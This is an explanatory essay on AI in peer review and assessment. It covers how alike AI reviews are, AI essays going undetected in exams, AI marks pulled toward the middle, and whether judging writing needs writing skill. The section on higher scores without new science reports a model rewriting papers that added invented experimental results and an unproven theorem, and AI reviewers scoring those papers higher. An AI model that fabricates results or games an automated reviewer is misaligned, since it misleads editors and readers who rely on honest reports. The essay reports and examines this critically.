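A good review may not help an editor who already has one like it. Suppose a paper has a fatal flaw that any single reviewer, human or AI, has a 50% chance of detecting. Three reviewers who work independently will all miss it one time in eight. If the three reviews instead come from a model that detects the same things every time, the flaw will be missed half the time, so the second and third reviews add nothing. Real models vary somewhat between runs, and human reviewers miss some of the same flaws because they trained in the same field, so the actual loss depends on how much the reviews overlap.

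A human reviewer who is unreasonably harsh on small samples harms only the few papers they review. If one model reviewed every submission to a conference and had the same bias, it would harm every paper with a small sample.

### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's models shouldn't write reviews, partly because the reviews are too alike. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured the similarity of two reviews by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. For a paper with *m* reviews, the within-paper similarity is the average over all pairs of them:

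2/[*m*(*m* − 1)] × Σ sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ), summed over all *i* < *j*.

Within-paper similarity is the average similarity between pairs of reviews of the same paper. When it is high, a second review gives the authors little new information. Across-paper similarity is the same average for pairs of reviews of different papers, and a high value means the reviews are generic.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reviewed 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and Baumann and colleagues compared the models' reviews with those the conference had received.

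| Similarity | ICLR reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Within a paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Within a paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Across papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Any two reviews of a paper will be somewhat similar because both summarize it. Removing the summaries and lists of strengths made the ICLR reviews much less similar to each other but hardly changed the similarity of the AI reviews. Each model reviewed each paper once, so the 0.882 figure comes from comparing reviews by models from two different companies.

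The models also reused stock phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 13 of the 60 papers, and "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 8. No phrase appeared in the real ICLR reviews of even 1% of papers. A stock phrase can still introduce a specific question, such as how the method handles missing data, so these counts are weaker evidence of generic reviewing than the similarity scores.

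The effect was much smaller in the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. Baumann and colleagues used Pangram's labels to compare the 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews with all the others. Across papers, the AI reviews had an average similarity of 0.486 and the others 0.467. If you drew one pair of reviews at random from each group, the AI pair would be more similar about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Among reviews of comparable length, that drops to about 54%.

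The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because both models received the same instructions and wrote reviews in the same format, averaging 1,341 words. Real reviewers write their own prompts, and some add their own notes. But the comparison of real reviews probably understates the problem, because a model had helped to write many of the other reviews.

### Counting shared criticisms

Two reviews can use similar language and still make different criticisms, so Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms themselves. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a match when both made the same point about the same thing. For two AI reviewers, 21% of pairs matched, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI models in this study also came from different companies.

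That sevenfold gap is partly due to the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers raised about four criticisms each and the human reviewers about nine. Two lists of four that agreed completely would have 4 matches among 16 pairs of criticisms, or 25%, while two lists of nine would have 9 among 81, or 11%. The AI reviewers' overlap was therefore about 84% of its maximum, and the human reviewers' about 27%. This adjustment is rough, because one criticism can match several others, but it suggests that the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the human reviewers.

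In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a model to list the problems raised in real reviews and match those that reviews shared. Overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. At ICLR, it rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. AI models also wrote the paper's text and code, under human direction.

Reviews of the same paper still mostly raise different problems. The average ICLR 2027 review raised 7.3 problems, and a third review added 5.5 that the first two had missed, 0.6 fewer than a year earlier.

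AI seems to explain part of the rise. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that the detector MELD flagged as AI text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. When Gusev had a model reword old human reviews while keeping their points, overlap rose by less than one point, so the flagged reviews must share more than style. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed. ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses", which could have steered reviewers toward the same major problems. Overlap also rose in the latest rounds of NeurIPS and ICML, but by only one and three points respectively.

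### Higher scores without new science

If the same few models review everything, authors can also learn what kind of writing those models score highly. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite 60 papers without any new experiments, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The gain appeared with all three reviewing models. The rewritten papers contained many more hedges, such as "suggests", and many more emphatic words, such as "robust".

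An increase of 0.45 is less than a quarter of the two-point gap between labeled ratings on ICLR's scale, so it would matter mostly for borderline papers. Some of the increase may be deserved, because clarity makes a paper better and human reviewers reward good presentation too. Baumann and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the rewritten versions, so they can't say how much of the increase came from real improvements in clarity.

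They read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained invented experimental results and another a new theorem without a proof. This is worse than appealing to a reviewer's taste in prose, because the models gave these two papers higher scores when they should have flagged the additions.

An author who knows which model a conference uses can test drafts on it before submitting. Authors could exploit human reviewers' tastes too, but they don't know who their reviewers will be, and what pleases one may annoy another. If nearly all authors tested their drafts on the model, they would gain little advantage over each other, but those who refused would be at a disadvantage. Papers would also become more alike. The average similarity between the 60 papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after the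 rewriting.

### Which scores predict acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also argue that scores from AI reviews are less informative than scores from human reviews. They took 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other review, and averaged each paper's AI and human scores separately. For each set of averages, they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

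However, area chairs read the scores before deciding, so the scores partly cause the decisions they predict. Even random scores would look predictive if chairs trusted them. The AI scores also influenced decisions, because people had submitted those reviews as their own, but most of these papers had more human reviews than AI ones.

That imbalance alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a paper has three human reviews and one AI review, all equally good, and the chair decides by the average of the four scores. If any two scores correlate at 0.18, as two reviewers' scores do at ICLR, the average human score will correlate with the overall average at 0.92 and the single AI score at 0.62. The first correlation is about 1.5 times the second, and the ratio is almost the same in the real data, where the correlations with the decision were 0.53 and 0.36.

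The gap shrank when the numbers of human and AI reviews were more even. Among 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the human scores had an AUC of 0.798 and the AI scores 0.751. The human scores may have been a little better, or chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-written, but the AUC can't distinguish between these explanations. All the scores together predicted decisions best, with an AUC of 0.884 for the 8,015 papers, as one would expect if chairs considered every score.

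These scores date from before the discussion, so they avoid one common source of circularity, in which reviewers revise their scores as a consensus forms. Gusev notes that ICLR later reset all its 2026 reviews to their pre-discussion state after a security incident. A fairer test would still need an outcome that the chairs didn't decide, such as the number of errors other researchers later found in the papers.

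### More theory and less data

The range of topics that reviews discuss can also narrow. Editors at *Organization Science* desk-reject most submissions that are heavily AI-written, and more than 30% of the journal's recent reviews contain some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words related to theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirical methods in 10,389 of the journal's reviews since 2021. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual emphasis.

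Reviews written entirely by AI focused more on theory (by 0.25 standard deviations) and less on data (by 0.28) than reviews with no AI text. Attention to the other three topics didn't differ significantly. As a group, the heavily AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics than the human ones.

Some of the shift toward theory may reflect vocabulary, because the list of theory words includes "framework" and "mechanism", which a model might use in criticizing almost anything. The shift away from data is surprising, because the scientists in the *Nature* study praised AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and methods. But a busy reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot probably gets a shallower reading than the study's agents gave.

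Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on editors' decisions. Editors were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to reject a paper if its reviews were entirely AI-written than if they contained no AI text, but the margin of error runs from about 8 points less likely to 17 points more likely. The researchers think editors are probably ignoring the AI reviews and relying on the human ones or their own judgment. It is also possible that the AI reviews made much the same recommendations as a person would have.

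The rejection rate could also stay the same while editors reject different papers. The randomized experiment at ICML, where the AI policy hardly affected acceptance, has the same limitation. The two groups' use of AI also differed less than their policies did. Dudík reports that Pangram classed only 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 37% under the looser policy.

### Whether consistency is a virtue

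Defenders of AI reviewing can reply that human peer reviewers agree too little. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, each rejected half of the papers the other accepted. An author whose career depends on an acceptance might reasonably prefer a predictable model to reviewers who disagree that often. Baumann and colleagues answer that combining reviews from different people partly cancels out their individual errors, but adding more reviews doesn't remove an error that every reviewer shares.

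Baumann and colleagues' data support this answer, but they also make a single AI review look better than the researchers suggest. The researchers call the correlation between AI and human scores weak, at 0.15. But the scores of two human reviewers of the same 60 papers had a correlation of only 0.14, so a model predicted a person's score about as well as another person did. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.49.

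If each reviewer's score correlates at *c* with the score of an outside person, and the reviewers correlate at *r* with each other, the average of *k* reviewers correlates with the outside person's score at

*c* × √(*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]).

| Reviewers averaged | Correlation with an outside person, human reviewers | Correlation with an outside person, AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
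| 3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Ten AI reviews would predict an outside person's opinion slightly less well than three human reviews. Two people and a model would do as well as three people, at 0.21, which fits the finding that replacing one human reviewer with AI does authors little harm. The exact values are uncertain because they come from so few papers, and another person's opinion isn't the truth about a paper. But the calculation shows how a model can match a single human reviewer and still make a poor panel.

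If three conferences make independent decisions, a good paper with a 50% chance at each has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. If all three use the same model and it rejects the paper, resubmitting is pointless. But using the same model would also stop people from resubmitting weak papers until they found a lenient committee. Whether a field benefits overall depends on whether missing good papers harms it more than publishing weak ones.

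### Different models and assigned roles

Using models from several companies isn't enough to restore the variety of a human panel, since both studies found high overlap between models from different companies. It may still be better than running one model three times, which neither study tried. Varying the instructions looks more promising, since the AI reviews that people generated with their own prompts and submitted to ICLR showed little extra similarity.

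A more elaborate system can also make reviews more varied. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), several agents search the literature and question the paper before writing the review, so repeated runs follow different leads. The system scored 0.31 on the study's measure of diversity, compared with at most 0.25 for simpler systems and 0.43 for human committees. Models fine-tuned to write reviews scored only 0.01 to 0.02, which means they wrote practically the same review every time.

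An editor could also assign roles, asking one model to check the statistics, another to compare the paper with earlier work and a third to make the best case for accepting it. This should reduce repetition, because each model would have a different task. But if all the models lack some information, such as which details particle physicists keep within their collaboration, assigning roles won't supply it.

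Reviews could also become more alike over time, because developers train reviewing models on public reviews, and models now write many of those. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found in experiments that training a model on AI reviews bunched its ratings together and made its reviews more alike, both for the same paper and across papers. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, so they don't show that a collapse in variety is inevitable.

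More varied reviews aren't necessarily better, since reviewers who commented at random would produce very varied reviews. A conference choosing between review panels should therefore count how many correct and important criticisms each extra review adds.

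## AI essays and AI examiners in grading

Language models can write student essays and mark them. Researchers have tested their writing by giving AI essays to human examiners, and their marking by comparing AI marks with human ones.

### Essays from a model

*Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) brings together five studies in which the linguists Kevin Jiang and Ken Hyland compared 145 essays by British students with 145 by ChatGPT on topics like transport, boxing and the lottery. ChatGPT's essays were fluent and clearly organized, but they contained fewer hedges and expressions of attitude, few questions to the reader and almost no personal asides. They relied on connectives like "moreover" and abstract phrases like "the role of", while the students more often wrote clauses that evaluated something.

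All five studies use the same 290 essays, so they don't independently confirm each other. Jiang and Hyland kept their prompts plain to see ChatGPT's default style, and a student who asked for a firmer opinion would probably have got one. A count of hedges also doesn't show what mark an examiner would give.

For an earlier study, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues invented 33 students at the University of Reading and entered them for online psychology exams in five modules. They submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 answers, written from one-sentence prompts, among 1,134 from real students. Some exams required short answers of up to 200 words, and others a 1,500-word essay. The markers did not know about the study and failed to flag 94% of the AI answers. On average, the AI answers scored about half a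 degree class higher than the students' work. The AI answers in a module would outscore an equal number of randomly chosen student answers 83.4% of the time.

Real students did better than AI in the third year, according to the BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests*, and the researchers thought GPT-4 might struggle with abstract reasoning. That comparison used only three AI essays, and the students took the exams at home, where some may also have used AI.

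Creel says experienced faculty can immediately spot work that took no real effort. The Reading markers didn't spot it, or at least didn't report it. Newer tests are smaller but had similar results. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), all but one of the graders said they couldn't tell AI answers from students', even after learning which were which. In *Can I Do Better Than AI*, ChatGPT took 15 minutes to write a literature review of about the same standard as one that took a medical student seven and a half hours. All 42 of ChatGPT's references were real, but its review lacked depth on the harder science.

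The admissions staff in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought a model had written, and their suspicions matched the results of the detector GPTZero about 70% of the time. But *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* found that using AI had no effect on who got in. Applicants may be penalized when a reader suspects AI, rather than for using it. Staff may also suspect AI partly because an essay is weak, since an automated grader scored the suspected essays lower too, though not by as much.

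### What a grade certifies

As the first section explained, a grade is a report on the student. An essay can support that report only because the student had to research a question and build an argument to write it. Once any student can get the same essay from a model, the essay, as *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) puts it, "ceases to be reliable evidence of learning".

Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 could write a first-class essay unaided, and only they get firsts. Now half of those 20 and half of the other 80 hand in AI essays good enough for a first. Sixty students get firsts, and 40 of them couldn't have earned one unaided. The chance that a student with a first could have written a first-class essay unaided drops from 100% to 33%.

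Better AI makes this worse. If the model could manage only a middling mark, a first would still mean something.

Universities can reasonably assess what students can do with AI, and some argue they should because graduates will use it at work. But this is a different skill from writing without AI, and the examiner has to separate what the student added from what the model would have written for anyone. Students may also learn less if they skip the writing, as discussed in an earlier section.

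Unsupervised assessment was imperfect evidence even before ChatGPT. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2020 analysis of 49 studies in which unsupervised test takers scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than supervised ones. The advantage was concentrated in tasks whose answers were easy to look up. Essays used to be fairly safe because a search engine couldn't supply an original one on the teacher's question, but a language model can.

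The obvious remedy is supervision, and the paper on the proof-based course recommends giving take-home exams less weight and adding in-class assessments. But Scarfe and colleagues point out that take-home exams depend less on memorization and are easier for students with mental health conditions or outside responsibilities. Hyland would also give credit for staged drafts and reflective commentaries, though a model can write those too. A short conversation with the student about the essay would be harder to fake.

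### Marks pulled towards the middle

AI marking appeals to universities because marking takes so much staff time. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments that students had submitted for their degrees. There were 761 assignments: 133 from Cambridge, 456 from Manchester Metropolitan and 172 from Nottingham. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's best prompt on the other 608.

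British universities mark out of 100. A mark of 70 or more is a first, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a third. The models' combined marks fell in the same class as the human mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of Nottingham's and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan's.

An examiner could have done about as well by giving every essay 65 without reading it. Human examiners had put 53% of the Cambridge essays in the 60s, so a fixed mark of 65 would have matched their class for all of those. At Manchester Metropolitan it would have matched 36%, slightly more than the models did. The models ranked essays better than chance, so their marks contained some information, but not enough to get the class right more often than the fixed mark.

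The main problem was that the models gave nearly every essay a middling mark. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which announced the first results in May, says that every model gave an essay that a human had marked 75 several points less, and one marked 50 several points more. In the full paper, the models on average marked first-class essays 11.9 points too low and essays below 50 about 11.6 points too high, but were off by less than two points on essays in the low 60s.

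A straight line describes this kind of pull:

AI mark = *a* + *b* × human mark.

A ten-point gap between two essays stays at ten points if *b* is 1 and shrinks if *b* is smaller. The first example in the table uses invented numbers and a mild pull. The second is roughly the line implied by the averages from Corsi and colleagues, who measured a *b* of 0.27.

| Human mark | Illustration: 20 + 0.68 × human mark | Approximate result: 44 + 0.27 × human mark |
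|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 61 | 60 |
| 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 75 | 71 | 64 |

Even the mild pull drops the essay marked 72 below a first. With the pull the researchers measured, both first-class essays fall to the low 60s. An essay would need a human mark of 96 to average 70 from the models, although marks for individual essays vary around that average.

### How much human markers disagree

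Some of this pull would appear with a second human examiner too. The slope depends on how closely the two sets of marks correlate (*r*) and how widely each is spread:

*b* = *r* × (spread of second marks / spread of first marks).

Suppose a second human examiner uses the scale as widely as the first, and their marks correlate at 0.68. Then *b* is also 0.68, and the illustration in the table describes the second examiner. Essays that the first examiner marked 75 get about 71 on average from the second, because some of the first marks were lucky. So of the 11 points that such an essay loses when the models mark it, about four could be ordinary disagreement between examiners. The rest comes from a weaker correlation and from the models' marks bunching together. A correlation of 0.45 and a spread 60% as wide, both within the range the researchers found, would give a *b* of 0.27.

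Corsi and colleagues cite older studies of British psychology degrees in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In their own study, the best AI ranking's correlation with the human marks was 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. The models therefore ranked Cambridge essays about as well as a second person might, but their results were near the bottom of the human range at Nottingham and slightly below it at Manchester Metropolitan. The comparison is rough because each essay in the new study had only one official mark.

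The University of Cambridge suspected that the models did better on its essays because those had the narrowest range of grades, but the full paper shows that the mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Even among essays in the 60s, the models' error was more than twice as large at Manchester as at Cambridge. A university therefore can't assume that a model tested elsewhere will work on its own essays.

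Better instructions didn't solve the problem. Giving the models the full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini worse, and warning them not to bunch their marks didn't help either. Averaging the marks of three models doesn't solve it, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. AI reviewers of research papers overlap in much the same way. The researchers also tried spreading the marks out to match the human range, but this magnified the mistakes too and increased the average error.

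Style also affected the models' marks more than the human marks. Measurable features of the prose, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging three models exaggerates the difference, but the same factors still explained more than 30% of the variation in each model's marks. Essays with complex sentences tended to get higher AI marks, while sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with human marks. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open models marked essays down for informal and non-native phrasing. Such marking would most disadvantage students writing in a second language, and would give them a good reason to have a model rewrite their essays before submitting them.

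### School essays and newer models

Other studies find the same pattern with different essays. In Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays and gave weak ones higher marks than humans did and strong ones lower marks. One of its marks differed from the human mark by 40 points. Its average was usually higher than the human average, whereas the models that marked the psychology essays were a little harsh on average.

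Researchers who study school essays usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ.

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays that a person scored *i* and the model scored *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Squaring the difference between the scores makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

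*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between two human raters on American school essays. None of the six models tested had a kappa above 0.30 with the human scores on those essays, or above 0.34 on essays by university students learning English. The models overrated short, undeveloped essays that addressed the question and underrated well-developed ones with spelling mistakes. But they were older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini.

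Newer models do better. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The best model's agreement with human scores was 0.60, below the 0.70 that testing organizations conventionally require. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that people had scored 6. But on a sample of 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, compared with 0.745 between human raters. With so few essays, Fable's true figure could be from about 0.59 to 0.85. Still, the strongest models may already agree with people on school essays as well as people agree with each other. Nobody seems to have repeated the university test with these models.

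Agreement with human raters is an imperfect measure of how well a model marks essays. Rangel and Davalos found that a formula using only word count, tuned on 100 human-scored essays, reached an agreement of 0.69 and beat every open model. Human scores rose steeply with length, while the models' scores rose much less. Longer school essays often say more, but some raters may be rewarding length itself, and a model that doesn't will look worse on this measure than it is.

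Combining the three best open models with the word count raised kappa to 0.76 and cut disagreements of two or more points from 7% of essays to 3%. Tuning the best model alone increased such disagreements to 20%. Stretching the university marks had similarly increased their average error. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score anything important, because students could earn marks by padding their essays.

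### Whether AI examiners favor AI essays

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for Estonia's school-leaving exam. An AI grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points. The same grader, which had instructions to be harsh, gave real students an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them 13.95.

This looks like favoritism, but the AI essays may have been better by the exam's criteria. To find out, people would need to mark both sets, so that the gap between AI and human marks can be compared. The AI grader gave the students about 4.3 points more than people did. If the gap was the same for the AI essays, people would have given those about 22.7, still far above the student average. A human mark below 22.7 would suggest favoritism.

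Other evidence is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for AI text in general, with no detectable additional preference for their own. However, choosing between two texts is a different task from marking an essay against criteria. In the admissions study, the automated grader gave lower scores to the essays that staff thought were AI-written, the opposite of what a strong bias towards AI prose would produce. An AI examiner that rewards complex sentences could still favor AI essays without identifying them as AI-written.

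### Second marking and feedback

AI marking is more reliable when the AI has less to judge. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), a model checked whether each argument on a list appeared in an essay, and its answers matched a person's 94.7% of the time. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 with human marks on handwritten exams graded with detailed marking schemes. The AI's marks were too high by an average of 0.68, which could still matter to a student near a grade boundary.

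In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied a computer vision exam in which two people graded each of 570 students. The two graders differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best of 171 AI setups was off by 1.64. These figures may not be directly comparable. If the researchers measured the AI against the average of the two graders, each grader was only about 1.3 points from that average, closer than the AI's 1.64. A short instruction to grade strictly was also enough to make 14 of 17 open models wrong by at least 8 points, and three of those stopped grading altogether.

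The evidence doesn't support averaging AI and human marks for university essays. An essay that a person marks 75 would get about 64 from the models, and the average of 69.5 would fall short of a first. A second model wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would probably make the same one.

The University of Cambridge suggests using AI as a "second pair of eyes" and sending an essay back to a person when the AI and human marks differ widely. This is sensible if the department allows for the AI's tendency to mark towards the middle. Otherwise the system would flag nearly every excellent or terrible essay. The department should check whether the AI mark is unusual for an essay with that human mark. If the model typically gives 64 to essays that people mark at 75, it is worth rechecking one that the model marks at 50, but not one it marks at 64.

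Feedback is a more promising use, because a student can question a comment and a teacher can correct it before it affects a grade. In the Cambridge-led project, AI feedback was three to eight times as long as the examiners'. When the researchers limited it to a similar length, staff and students had difficulty telling the two apart. Mathew and colleagues found that models' comments were consistent with their scores, with more praise for higher-scoring essays. But if a score is wrong, comments that agree with it will also be misleading.

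A student who asks a model to predict a mark runs the same risk. The line fitted to the Corsi results gives a predicted mark of about 56 for an essay that would earn 45, so the students who most need to revise would be told they were doing fine.

Many students in the project said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work, and staff worried about losing students' trust. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* recommends that people keep authority over final marks whatever else AI does, and that universities test any system on their own essays and keep testing it after they adopt it. Repeated testing is necessary because companies keep replacing their models, and Rangel and Davalos found that some newer versions agreed with human raters less than the ones they replaced.

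## Whether judging writing requires being able to write

The University of Cambridge recommends keeping people in charge of final marks, but this helps only if those people can tell a good essay from a bad one. Many writers believe this ability comes from writing. If they are right, an editor who has a model write everything may slowly get worse at editing, and there is little reason to expect a model that writes dull prose to judge other people's writing well.

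The belief that judging writing requires being able to write can mean that only someone who can produce good work can judge it. It can also mean that a judge must have learned to recognise what makes one text better than another, which a person might be able to do without writing well. Or it can mean only that people usually learn to recognise this by practising writing.

The way writers revise suggests that people can judge good work without being able to produce it. Writers have to see that a draft is bad before they can improve it, and many can see this in drafts they never manage to fix. If people could recognize only work at or below their own level, nobody would notice a better writer. Maxwell Perkins edited Fitzgerald and Hemingway but wrote no novels himself.

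### The diner and the cook

In the *Politics* (book III, chapter 11), Aristotle argues that in some arts the maker isn't the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the diner judges a meal better than the cook. Aristotle is considering whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account, and he is answering the possible objection that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor treated a patient properly.

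The diner has this authority because the meal is for the diner. Readers have it too, since a reader who gets lost halfway through a paragraph knows something about it that the author doesn't. But a diner can't taste whether the kitchen stored the chicken safely, and a reader who finds a methods section clear may not know whether the method is sound. Aristotle allows for this too. He says that we trust the judgment of people who have studied medicine as part of their education no less than that of practising doctors.

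Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The kinsmen are good judges of wine whether or not they have ever made any.

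Hume thinks a good critic needs practice, along with good sense, delicate taste, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. By practice he means working in an art but also looking at many examples of it, so a critic could get much of that practice by reading.

### Passing as a physicist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the field as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with practitioners, and they can have it without working in the field themselves.

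Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for more than thirty years when he tested the idea on himself in 2006. One gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions that needed no calculation, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine researchers in the field then tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven of them couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

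The test involved one unusually well-prepared sociologist and nine judges. Collins answered questions convincingly, but nobody asked him to find the flaw in a manuscript, which is a different task. Still, Collins and Evans point out that peer review already depends on interactional expertise. Editors welcome a statistician's review of a cancer trial, even if the statistician has never treated a patient.

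A language model looks like an extreme case of interactional expertise, since it learned whatever it knows about physics from text. But passing the test Collins passed would be weak evidence of a model's expertise, because developers train models to imitate the writing they learn from. The mistakes AI reviewers make are better evidence. In the study of *Nature* papers, scientists complained most often that the models did not account for what was normal in a field, such as CERN's practice of keeping some details internal. Collins could have learned about that practice in casual conversation with physicists, who might never think to write it down.

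### Weak students as graders

The best-known evidence that judgment depends on ability comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). In its grammar study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question test. For each question, they decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. They also estimated how they had done compared with their classmates.

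Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each graded five classmates' tests, which covered the range of scores in the class, then looked at their own test again and re-rated themselves.

| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile on the test | 10th | 89th |
| Their own estimate of it | 61st | 70th |
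| Correlation between grades given to classmates and true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average error per test graded | 3.5 questions | 1.8 questions |
| Self-rating after grading | No significant change | Rose |

The weak students still thought they had done well after seeing better answers than their own. Kruger and Dunning argue that the ignorance that leads people to a wrong answer also keeps them from recognizing a right one.

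This is weaker support for the writers' belief than it appears, because nobody in the study wrote anything. Taking the test and grading it both meant choosing the correct wording. A student who thinks "between you and I" is correct will choose it and then give a classmate credit for it. The study therefore shows that judging grammar requires knowing grammar, but it doesn't show that judging requires being able to write, since a proofreader who had never written a paragraph could have scored 20 and graded the other tests perfectly.

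Teaching can also improve judgment. In another study, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles, and half then received about ten minutes of training in solving such puzzles. Kruger and Dunning report that improving participants' skills helped them see the limits of their ability. Unlike logic, however, good prose mostly doesn't have rules that can be taught in ten minutes.

### How much of the effect is statistical

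People now use "the Dunning-Kruger effect" to mean that incompetent people are too incompetent to know it. Critics argue that the gap between people's test scores and their self-ratings would appear even if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves.

Suppose the students in the grammar study had no idea how they'd done, and all guessed the 68th percentile, the average guess. Students in the bottom quarter of any class are at about the 12th percentile on average, so they would have overrated themselves by about 55 points. The top quarter, at about the 87th, would have underrated themselves by about 20. The actual errors were 51 and 19 points. A class with no self-knowledge would therefore have produced almost the same result, even though its weakest students would have known no less than the others about how they'd done.

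Regression to the mean, which also affects second examiners, occurs whenever two measurements correlate imperfectly: people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, add that researchers often make this worse by "double-dipping", or using one test both to sort people into groups and to check their self-ratings. A student who has an unlucky day then lands in the bottom group and looks overconfident because of the same low score.

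In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) argues that weak performers still tend to overestimate themselves when researchers rank people by a separate measure of skill. In one study, researchers sorted economics students by earlier grades, then asked them to estimate their marks on a new exam. The pattern shrank but didn't disappear. Dunning also cites two studies by Jansen and colleagues, each with more than 3,500 people, in which the best-fitting statistical model assumed that weak performers were worse at judging their own answers.

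McIntosh and Della Sala reply that this assumption improved the fit only slightly, and that the improvement is invisible on a graph that divides people into quarters. Avoiding double-dipping doesn't remove regression, because regression occurs whenever a correlation is imperfect. Replication Index similarly objects that Kruger and Dunning's 2002 reply dealt with unreliable tests, when the main criticism was that regression combines with most people's belief that they are above average.

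Researchers still disagree about some of the newer evidence too. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) found that people misjudged their own intelligence by equal amounts at every level of intelligence. Hiller (2023) thinks this result probably came from how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted self-ratings into IQ scores.

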